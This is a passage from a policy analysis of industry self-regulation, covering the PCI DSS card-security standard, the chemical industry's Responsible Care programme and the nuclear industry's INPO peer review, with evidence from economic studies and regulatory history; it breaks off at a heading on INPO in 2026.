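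Verizon defended the standard in the same way as Visa. Its press release *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015) says that no company in the breaches Verizon had studied was fully compliant when the breach happened, and its 2017 report repeated the claim. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because four in five companies without a known breach were also failing their interim assessments in 2014, so one would expect most breached companies to fail. Investigators also look harder after a theft, and they know how the thieves got in. A fair test would examine similar breached and unbreached firms with equal care, without telling the examiner which had been breached.

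If Verizon is right, though, Visa's waiver has little practical value. A merchant qualifies only if investigators find no evidence of non-compliance, and none of the breached companies Verizon studied was fully compliant.

### Who pays the assessor

The merchant chooses the assessor and can switch to another the next year, so an assessor who finds too many faults risks losing a client. An assessor who also sells security services has a reason to find the faults that its own products fix. The same conflict exists in ISO/IEC 27001 certification, but the stakes are higher under PCI DSS because a failed report can lead to monthly charges. The Council can withdraw an assessor's approval, which is a check on the worst work, but the merchant still pays the assessor.

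In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, ordered nine assessment companies to explain how they carried out their audits. It asked how often they found clients non-compliant, how far clients could influence the reports, and whether the firms also did forensic work after breaches. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any company of wrongdoing. The best figures on compliance come from Verizon, one of the nine companies whose business the FTC was examining.

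### The merchants' complaint

Retailers have long argued that the card brands wrote rules that make others pay for the card's weaknesses. In 2007, American cards had a magnetic stripe that anyone with the stolen data could copy. The National Retail Federation, the retailers' trade association, pointed out that year that merchants kept card numbers partly because the card companies wanted them to settle disputed charges. It asked the companies to drop this requirement, which would let merchants avoid storing numbers that could be stolen.

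After intruders broke into the network of Genesco, a shoe retailer, in 2010, Visa collected about $13 million from Genesco's two acquiring banks, which recovered it from Genesco. Genesco sued Visa in 2013, asserting the banks' claims because it had no contract of its own to sue on. It argued that Visa had not shown that any violation of the standard allowed a theft, and that the charges were penalties unenforceable under contract law. The dispute shows the weak point of enforcement by contract. Visa wrote the rule, decided that someone had broken it, set the amount and collected the money before any court saw the evidence.

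The brands reply that everyone in the system benefits from secure payments and that merchants hold data that only they can protect. When a shop loses card numbers, the issuers bear the cost of new cards and fraud. If the shop paid nothing, it would have little reason to spend money on protection. Visa's banks also accepted its rules as a condition of joining.

Merchants and card companies both have a point, because both can reduce the harm. Merchants can protect or delete the data they hold, and card companies can make stolen data useless, for instance with chips that produce a new code for each payment. If only merchants pay, card companies have too little reason to add such protections. A more balanced body might have divided the cost differently, but it would probably have taken longer than the roughly three years between CISP and a common standard.

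### Version 4

The Council published version 4.0 in March 2022 and retired the previous version two years later. Verizon's *PCI DSS Requirements for Banks* counts 13 new requirements that took effect in March 2024 and 51 more that merchants had to meet by 31 March 2025. A minor revision, 4.0.1, has been the only active version since the end of 2024.

Two of the new requirements deal with a kind of theft that the original text didn't address. Online shops often load scripts from other companies into their payment pages, and an attacker who alters one of those scripts can copy a card number as the customer types it. Encryption and careful storage don't prevent this. Merchants must now keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages, authorise each one, and check the pages for unauthorised changes.

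Many small merchants found these rules hard to meet. In January 2025, two months before the deadline, the Council removed both requirements from the shortest questionnaire, which is for online merchants that outsource all handling of card data. Those merchants instead have to confirm that their sites are not open to script attacks. The same month, the Council set up a task force to reconcile the newest requirements with what merchants could put into practice, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

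In most places, the other new requirements applied to merchants through their contracts with banks. In Nevada, they also became law on 31 March 2025 without a new vote in the legislature, because the state's statute refers to the current version of the standard and its compliance dates.

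## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's code

The card companies could enforce their standard because merchants depended on banks. The chemical manufacturers' trade association had much less power over its members. It made its code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership, but for more than a decade it did not require anyone outside the industry to check whether members followed the code. Responsible Care is still a private programme. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) 1992 federal rule on preventing chemical disasters developed in parallel and was based on other documents.

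### Bhopal and the industry's reputation

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association launched Responsible Care in 1985, by most accounts. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, who studied the Canadian programme, report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000.

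In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), now the American Chemistry Council, took up Responsible Care in 1988, but its members did not ratify it until October 1989 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

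A company with a good safety record could therefore suffer for a competitor's accident. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, called Bhopal "the wake-up call" because it showed that Dow faced this risk. Nash finds that trade associations' environmental codes emerged only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

### What members had to do

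The American programme had ten guiding principles and six codes of management practice, with over 100 practices between them. The codes covered:

- community awareness and emergency response;
- pollution prevention;
- process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases;
- employee health and safety;
- distribution;
- product stewardship, which deals with how suppliers and customers handle chemicals.

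The codes specified what companies had to manage but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices or by redesigning a production process.

Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the CMA a report signed by its chief executive. The CMA's policy was to revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the code, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for that reason. A CMA board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of expulsions, since it often restricts competitors from punishing one another under a collective agreement.

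One of the easier commitments was to tell the public about environmental and safety policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer advocacy organisation, tested this by telephoning 192 participating facilities with nine questions about their policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded and that 17 percent of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

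### Pollution

King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic chemicals that factories report releasing. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990, but members tended to be large and owned about a third of the facilities.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, measured by the smallest spill that must be reported. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so those amounts counted equally. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions.

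Members' scores did not improve faster than non-members'. In King and Lenox's simpler regressions, members improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year in the comparison of whole firms. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a ninth of a standard deviation of the annual change. In a fixed-effects model, which removes lasting differences between firms, the estimate was still negative but no longer significant. That estimate depends only on firms that joined or left the programme during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that it slowed improvement down.

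The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Reductions sped up after 1990, almost entirely among non-members, whose annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the firms that had not joined.

They also found that members polluted more than other firms of their size and sector when the programme began. Firms chose whether to join, as they do with ISO/IEC 27001 certification, and this can skew a simple comparison of members with non-members. The code would look less effective than it was if firms joined because they had trouble cutting pollution, and more effective if they had already planned to cut it.

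Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this effect in a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, a method that relies on the part of a firm's decision to join that is unrelated to the pollution of the plant being studied. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, and joining would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. If the pressure in New Jersey affects the Louisiana plant only in this way, a later change in that plant's emissions can be credited to the programme.

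They estimate that member plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase from joining offset nearly four years of reductions at the average plant.

The method depends on the plants not affecting one another. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its plants in Louisiana, the estimate would make the programme look better than it was, so this can't explain the bad result. But if Dow moved dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the estimated effect would include a rise in pollution that the programme did not cause.

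The size of the increase is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used data from 2,735 plants and found no reduction in pollution per employee, and increases of 7 to 9 percent in toxic air pollution in several specifications. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

### Accidents

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found a much better result for safety in 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. Their presentation of the work defines an accident as one that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital. Because firms chose whether to join, the study used the regulatory pressure they faced over pollution, which should affect whether a firm joined but not the number of accidents at its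 plants.

By this method, joining Responsible Care reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. Matching, which compared member plants with non-member plants that looked equally likely to be in the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants a year.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. For accidents that involved process safety or a violation of the codes, the first method gives a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice the reduction for all accidents. These accidents are a subset of the total, so they can't fall by more than the total unless other accidents rise. The larger estimates are therefore probably imprecise. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran calculate that even the smaller reduction saved $180 million a year.

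### Why both findings can hold

A company has strong reasons of its own to prevent an explosion, which can kill its workers and destroy its plant, but it suffers much less of the harm from its routine emissions. Members would therefore have had reason to follow each other's advice on process safety without any threat of punishment, while following advice on cutting pollution often meant spending money to benefit the neighbours. A code without sanctions should work better for process safety than for pollution.

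Member companies also had a shared interest in preventing one another's accidents, because an accident at one firm could lower the share prices of others. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) tracked the shares of other firms with chemical operations, 735 in all, for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. The loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and negligible after the program began.

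Accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry once the programme existed, and non-members benefited as much as members. Barnett and King think the programme reassured people by opening plants to visitors and coordinating the response to accidents. Investors may also have expected new federal safety rules to prevent the worst disasters. But those rules would cover both members and non-members, so they do not easily explain why it mattered whether the firm that had the accident was a member.

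Members could protect the industry's reputation without cutting their emissions. King and Lenox make this point by contrasting chemical companies with fishermen, who lose their own catch if they overfish, while polluting companies mainly suffer if the public notices.

Selection can also make simple comparisons misleading. In the earlier version of their pollution paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that average toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year among members between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6 percent among non-members. But members started out dirtier, and King and Lenox found that plants with unusually high emissions tended to improve faster the next year anyway. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared similar plants, the members' advantage disappeared.

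Selection could still affect the accident result. Regulators who press a firm about pollution may prompt it to replace old equipment, and the new equipment may be safer. The economists would then credit the programme with a safety improvement that came from regulatory pressure. The pollution and accident studies are consistent with each other, but neither was an experiment, and the favourable result on accidents is no more secure than the unfavourable one on pollution.

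### Third-party certification and RC14001

The association added outside checks slowly. In 1996 it introduced a review in which people from other chemical companies examined a member's management systems. The reviewers did not audit the company or look for legal violations.

In June 2002 the association approved mandatory third-party certification. Auditors started work after the program launched in 2004, certification became compulsory in 2005, and every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007. Members must renew their certificates every three years.

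Members can choose between the Responsible Care Management System, which covers the association's own programme, and RC14001, which combines that programme with ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems. RC14001 therefore adds requirements on health, safety and security to ISO 14001. A company whose customers already expect ISO 14001 can use a single audit for both ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. Here a consensus standard became part of an industry code, the reverse of what happened when the British security code became ISO/IEC 27001.

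Several pressures led to the change. Li and colleagues write that government regulation had caught up with the programme by 2002, outsiders had lost interest in it and some members were distancing themselves from it. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites a count by Phillips in which laws and regulations covered 13 percent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 percent in 2002. Academic criticism may also have contributed. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme. When Lenox presented his follow-up work in 2002, the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution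 problems* (2002).

Neither of two studies detected an effect from certification, which should have helped if the lack of outside checks was the main weakness. Both compared the change among members after 2005 with the change among non-members over the same years. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms between 1996 and 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period.

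Certification may have helped despite these results. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. Members also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and any improvements they made before 2005 would count towards the period without certification. But a large effect would probably have shown up in at least one of the studies.

As with ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate covers the management system, and a company can have a working system without polluting less than its competitors. Certification also did not change the aspect of the programme that mattered most to King and Lenox, which was that members set their own targets.

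The accident benefit seems to have faded. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found a large difference in accidents between members and non-members from 1988 to 2001, but Li and colleagues, in a 2014 draft, found no significant difference from 1995 to 2010. Li and colleagues suggest that only early adopters benefited or that the rest of the industry caught up. Non-members had a legal reason to catch up, because from 1992 many of their plants had to follow a federal rule on process safety.

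### How process safety became law

The text of that rule draws more on the work of engineers and oil companies than on Responsible Care. In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers responded to Bhopal by setting up the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which in 1989 published guidelines for managing hazardous processes. In January 1990 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published Recommended Practice 750, *Management of Process Hazards*. This voluntary standard described a management system with eleven elements, including analysing what could go wrong, reviewing changes to equipment before making them, keeping critical equipment in good condition and investigating incidents.

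By then the industry had suffered further disasters at home. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers. In July 1990 another killed 17 at an ARCO Chemical plant in nearby Channelview. OSHA proposed a process-safety rule later that month. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, enacted that November, ordered OSHA to issue a process-safety standard within a year and specified its minimum contents. OSHA missed the deadline and issued the final rule, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals, in February 1992.

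The rule has fourteen elements, which include most of those in Recommended Practice 750 in some form. OSHA wrote its own text instead of incorporating the API document by reference. It drew on the industry's guidance and added separate elements on subjects such as employee participation and contractor safety. The rule applies to any process that holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, and to most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid. Employers who break it face inspections and fines, whether or not they belong to a trade association.

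A careful company that wanted to run a reactor hotter than its designers intended would follow Recommended Practice 750 and first review the technical basis and safety effects of the change. OSHA's rule requires every covered employer to have written procedures for such a review and to follow them before making the change, and an inspector can ask for the records.

OSHA's rule also leaves room for private standards by requiring employers to inspect and test equipment according to "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" without listing them all. In practice, employers turn to documents from API and other standards bodies, which can revise them without a change to the regulation. This keeps the law from citing outdated editions, but it leaves employers and inspectors to argue about which practices count.

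The legal text of this rule came from OSHA and Congress, and the private guidance closest to it came from API and the chemical engineers. Responsible Care had its own process-safety code, prompted by the same disaster as the rule, and some of the same companies worked on the various documents. But Responsible Care contributed to the law at most indirectly, through members who had already adopted similar practices and had less reason to oppose a rule that would bind their competitors.

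### Official recognition and status in 2026

The federal government did give members some credit in practice. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that OSHA carried out fewer planned inspections of participants than of other companies, and that these inspections were possibly more lenient. Planned inspections are a good test of favourable treatment because accidents and complaints do not trigger them. However, participants were no less likely to be inspected overall. The favourable treatment may have been a reasonable response to the early accident record, but it also rewarded firms for membership while nobody outside the industry was checking their compliance.

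The security code came closer to formal recognition. The association adopted it in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and required third-party verification. According to the association, the Coast Guard accepted the code as equivalent to its port-security requirements, and New Jersey, New York and Maryland used it as a model for state programmes. Such acceptance let a company meet a public requirement by following a private code, but did not make the code binding on anyone else.

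Congress then authorised a federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants, which the Department of Homeland Security put into effect in 2007. The law allowed the department to approve private security programmes in place of its own requirements. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023. The association's members still had a security code, but it had never applied to other companies.

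OSHA's process-safety rule remains in force in 2026 with the same fourteen elements as in 1992. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which the rule covered, killed 15 workers. OSHA sought comments on modernising the rule in 2013 and again in 2022 but did not complete a revision in those years. Responsible Care also continues as a private programme, with stricter audit requirements than the federal rule. OSHA requires employers to audit their compliance at least every three years but lets them use their own staff, whereas the association has required outside auditors since 2005.

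## INPO: peer review in nuclear power

American nuclear utilities began reviewing one another's plants about a year after the Three Mile Island accident, whereas chemical manufacturers took two decades after Bhopal to require outside audits. The utilities did this through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that they finance and that has no legal power over them. Most of INPO's work is still private and confidential. Its accreditation of training programmes shaped a federal rule in 1993, but only after a consumer group sued the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for leaving training to the industry.

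### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and one of its two reactors began losing cooling water. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of similar design, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling before they understood what was happening. Neither the manufacturer nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made sure that a warning about that incident reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

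Training had been weak for years. NRC historians describe a review, done before the accident, in which the nuclear engineer Forrest Remick found that plants commonly relied on rote memorization and indifferent instructors.

The accident also hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. The NRC had other reactors from the same manufacturer shut down for changes, and it stopped issuing operating licences for about a year. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain how the utilities responded. The title refers to the risk that the worst operator in the country could get everyone's plants closed. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which the members of an industry hold one another to a common standard.

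The utilities founded INPO in Atlanta in December 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says that they acted on the recommendation of President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, which reported that October. But the NRC's report on the lessons of the accident, also from October, already mentions the industry's stated plans for INPO, so the utilities seem to have settled on the idea before the commission published its advice. They had reason to hurry, since a weak response would have invited Congress to design something harsher.

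Most utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a company could tell neighbouring utilities how to avoid a pump failure without losing business to them.

### An evaluation

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team combines INPO's own staff with operators, engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. They spend about two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and reading records, and compare what they find with INPO's performance objectives. These objectives describe excellent practice, which goes beyond compliance with NRC regulations.

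INPO then writes a report, and the utility must reply in writing on every area that needs improvement. The next team checks whether the utility did what it promised. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and shares the rating with the chief executive but not the public.

The chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting where they discuss the evaluations. The head of a company with a poorly rated plant has to explain the problems to the others and describe a plan to fix them. According to Claims Journal, Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said that he always knew what was happening at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants.

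That attention is probably the main effect of the meeting. A chief executive who has never heard of a maintenance problem can overrule a plant manager who needs $20 million to fix it. Refusing the money is harder if the chief executive must account for the problem to fifty peers the following year.

Unlike a card-security assessor, INPO cannot lose a client by being strict, because a utility cannot switch to a more lenient reviewer. But INPO's members fund it and their executives sit on its board, so it is less independent than a government inspector. Its reviewers also come from companies that will be reviewed in turn. That could make them lenient, although they also have a stake in finding a plant where an accident might ruin the industry.

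INPO also collects and circulates reports of equipment failures and near misses, which nobody did properly before Three Mile Island. In the early 1980s the NRC endorsed INPO's central screening of these events because it would mean each utility didn't have to evaluate all of them itself.

### Insurance and shared liability

A bad INPO rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, but the owner had only about $300 million of property insurance. In 1980, utilities set up a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to insure a reactor and at what price.

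Insurance usually gives a firm less reason to be careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm only if their monitoring and pricing outweigh this effect. In nuclear power, the insurer does not have to build its own inspectorate from scratch. The policyholders also own the insurer, so they bear the cost if it charges a dangerous plant too little.

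Congress also made the utilities liable for one another's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what a plant owner could owe the public, and a 1975 amendment added a second layer of coverage. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute. The maximum is now about $158 million per reactor, paid in annual instalments, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. At the maximum, the owners of all 95 reactors would together contribute about $15 billion.

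This arrangement only partly explains why INPO was founded. In 1979 the maximum was $5 million per reactor, far less than a long shutdown would have cost. Congress raised it to $63 million only in 1988, when INPO was already well established. The pool has never been used, because the owner's own insurance covered the claims from Three Mile Island. Companies first feared closure, and shared liability later gave them a further reason to watch each other.

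### Peach Bottom

INPO's methods depend on executives caring what their peers think. INPO criticised the way Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the company's management did not make the changes INPO wanted.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The company disciplined the operators and drew up a recovery plan. In January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, sent the company's leaders a scathing letter that put much of the blame on senior management. The letter became public, and within months the company's president resigned and its chairman took early retirement. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million in August 1988 and let the plant restart in 1989.

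The NRC could close the plant, but it is awkward for a federal agency to tell a private company that its chief executive is the problem. INPO could say so with the authority of the rest of the industry, but it couldn't shut down a reactor. INPO's criticism had achieved little while the plant was running and earning money. After the closure, the company needed the goodwill of both bodies to reopen, and the same kind of criticism helped to remove its leaders.

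This is only one case, but the sequence of events suggests that much of INPO's influence came from the regulator. The chemical manufacturers' association also had peer pressure, but for most of its history no comparable agency backed its code.

### Training: from a private programme to a federal rule

Training accreditation is the clearest example of codification in INPO's history. The process involved a statute, a policy statement, two lawsuits and a rejected draft.

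In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress directed the NRC to issue "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance" on training plant staff, and gave it a year. The NRC's staff proposed a rule in February 1984. It would have required a "systems approach to training", a method that the Department of Defense had already used. A plant that follows it must:

1. analyse what each job requires;
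2. turn the analysis into learning objectives;
3. design and run training that meets those objectives;
4. test whether trainees have mastered them;
5. revise the training according to how people perform on the job.

A plant might decide that chemistry technicians need training to sample the reactor's cooling water, specify what a correct sample involves, and test each technician on taking one. If technicians later kept contaminating their samples, the plant would have to change the training.

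The industry objected to the rule but had little objection to its method. INPO had begun its own accreditation in August 1983, when a new national board approved five training programmes at Duke Power's Oconee plant. *Training and Qualification*, the NRC's history of the subject, records that INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned that a rule would "end the march to excellence". Industry representatives feared that utilities would settle for the legal minimum. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky was not persuaded. In a related dispute over the experience required of control-room shifts, he wrote that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members".

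At first, the industry mostly got what it wanted. In March 1985 the NRC issued a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation and put off any new training rule for at least two years while the agency watched the results. The utilities had promised that each plant fuelled before 1985 would have ten training programmes ready for accreditation. Pate said that INPO would publicly name those that missed its deadlines. By early 1986 INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. After two years of observing INPO's teams and auditing eight utilities itself, the NRC concluded that training was improving and renewed the policy in 1988.

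Public Citizen, the consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, argued that Congress had asked for binding rules. Its first lawsuit failed because the group sued too late to challenge the 1985 statement and too early to challenge the NRC's refusal to write a rule. The 1988 revision allowed a second challenge. In April 1990 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for Public Citizen in an opinion by Chief Judge Wald (1990).

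The statute allowed "guidance" but said that the regulations or guidance must establish "instructional requirements". The court held that a policy utilities were free to ignore did not require anything. The Justice Department's brief to the Supreme Court, *Nuclear Management and Resources Council, Inc., Petitioner v. Public Citizen, et al* (1990), argued that this reading made the word "guidance" meaningless. It added that the policy did create requirements in practice, because the NRC could still issue orders to individual plants with poor training.

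Four judges on the appeals court agreed with the government about the statute but still voted against rehearing the case. Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote for them, thought the statute unusual and expected that the NRC could write a rule preserving most of the flexibility it wanted. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in November 1990. The ruling decided only that this statute demanded more than reliance on a private programme, so it doesn't stop agencies in general from relying on such programmes.

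The NRC did much as Williams suggested. Its staff produced a draft rule in April 1991, but the commissioners unanimously rejected it as "highly prescriptive" and likely to disrupt successful programmes. They told the staff to require the systems approach and to cover the same jobs as INPO's accreditation. Thirty people and organisations commented on the new version, nearly all of them from the industry. *Implementation of Commission Action* (Bahadur, 1993), which sent the notice for publication, shows that the NRC renamed one job category to match the title of INPO's programme. In the notice, the NRC also assured plants that the rule would not require further rigorous job analysis, because the work behind the accredited programmes was adequate.

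The final rule, 10 CFR 50.120, came out in April 1993, and plants had to comply by 22 November. It covers nine categories of staff, such as shift supervisors, electricians and radiation-protection technicians. Separate licensing rules cover control-room operators.

### What the training rule took from INPO

The rule requires the systems approach but not INPO accreditation, which is one accepted way to comply. A plant that loses its accreditation has not necessarily broken the law, because INPO's board measures plants against a standard of excellence, while the NRC enforces a minimum. The NRC looks into the reasons for a withdrawal and inspects immediately if the training process has broken down or a safety problem has come to light.

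NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO included terms to preserve this separation. The NRC agreed not to duplicate INPO's training documents or cite them as a way of meeting NRC requirements, to avoid "codifying" them. Both sides had an interest in this. If the NRC had written INPO's criteria into law, every shortfall from excellence would have become a violation, and the utilities on INPO's board would have had a reason to lower the criteria.

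The law took its method from the Defense Department and its scope from INPO, without adopting INPO's text. This is a weaker form of codification than Nevada's statute on PCI DSS, which gave a private text the force of law, but it has lasted more than three decades.

Utilities kept seeking accreditation after training became a legal duty, so Wilkinson's prediction did not come true, at least in its strongest form. This was a mild test, however, because the commissioners had shaped the rule to fit the existing programme. The staff's more prescriptive draft might have done more of the harm he feared.

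### Shutdowns, output and accidents

The industry's performance improved after 1979. The average American reactor had several unplanned shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The fleet's capacity factor (its output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year) rose from about 60 percent in 1980 to above 90 percent in the years before 2010.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but these figures can't show how much. Every utility joined, so members can't be compared with non-members, as they were in the studies of Responsible Care. Other things also changed over the same years. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that the accident brought more regulation and stricter enforcement, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, a Virginia Tech thesis, credits both federal officials and the industry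 with the higher standards. Operators also gained experience. In the 1990s several poorly performing plants closed, which raised the average, and many states opened electricity generation to competition, which rewarded owners for keeping reactors running.

Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect on the fleet and found that it led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This is useful support, but every company in the industry belongs to INPO, so the finding is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about what else was affecting performance at the time.

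Shutdowns and output also measure reliability better than they measure the risk of a disaster. Unplanned shutdowns put stress on safety systems, so having fewer is good for safety. But a company can also raise its output by postponing an inspection.

There is very little data on disasters themselves. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have now run for about 5,000, with no other accident of that kind at a large plant. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, the single accident would have had an 8 percent chance of falling within the first 400. This is decent evidence that reactors became safer, though far from proof, and it doesn't show how much of any improvement was due to INPO rather than the NRC.

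### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant whose earlier incident could have served as a warning before Three Mile Island, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water rapidly, as at Three Mile Island, and would have depended on its emergency systems.

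The corrosion had gone on for years, although the NRC had written to plants about the danger of boric acid in 1988. Neither INPO's evaluations nor the NRC's inspections stopped it, and the NRC regarded the plant as a good performer. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the owner, FirstEnergy, had strongly influenced the delay.

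The plant stayed closed for two years. FirstEnergy paid an NRC fine of more than $5 million and later $28 million to settle a federal criminal case, in which it admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the reactor's condition.

The failure at Davis-Besse is awkward for INPO because it happened in the area where peer review should be strongest. Engineers from other plants knew that boric acid corrodes steel, and an accident at Davis-Besse would have hurt them all. But a visiting team sees a plant for two weeks, and much of what it learns depends on what the staff tell it. The regulator had made INPO's criticism effective at Peach Bottom, but at Davis-Besse both INPO and the regulator had too favourable a view of the plant.

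### The argument over secrecy

INPO's reports on individual plants are confidential. Under the 2007 agreement, NRC inspectors could read them at the plant and senior officials could read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The NRC could publish broad results for the industry but had to keep INPO's operating data on individual plants confidential, except for data on radiation exposure.

People who live near a plant have good reason to object. The same agreement says that the NRC intends to minimise inspections that duplicate INPO's evaluations. To the extent that it does, INPO is doing part of the regulator's work, and the public loses a report it could have read if the NRC had inspected the plant itself. The public also can't check whether INPO is as tough as people in the industry say.

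INPO and its members reply that confidentiality produces candour. A shift supervisor is more likely to admit to a visiting engineer that a procedure doesn't work if the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and the engineer is more likely to write a blunt report. The appeals court in Washington gave this argument legal weight in 1992, in a case that another arm of Public Citizen had brought to obtain INPO's reports on plant events. It held that the NRC could withhold commercial information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish, because companies might otherwise stop supplying it.

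The claim about candour seems hard to test, since there is no set of public INPO reports to compare with the private ones.

Davis-Besse is evidence that confidentiality doesn't guarantee candor. INPO has also used publicity to press utilities, as when Pate threatened to name those that missed the accreditation deadlines. His letter to Philadelphia Electric also had an effect through publicity, whoever released it. A reasonable compromise would keep the interviews and detailed findings private but publish each plant's overall rating, though plants would then have more reason to argue with INPO over ratings and to hide problems from its teams.

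### INPO in 2026

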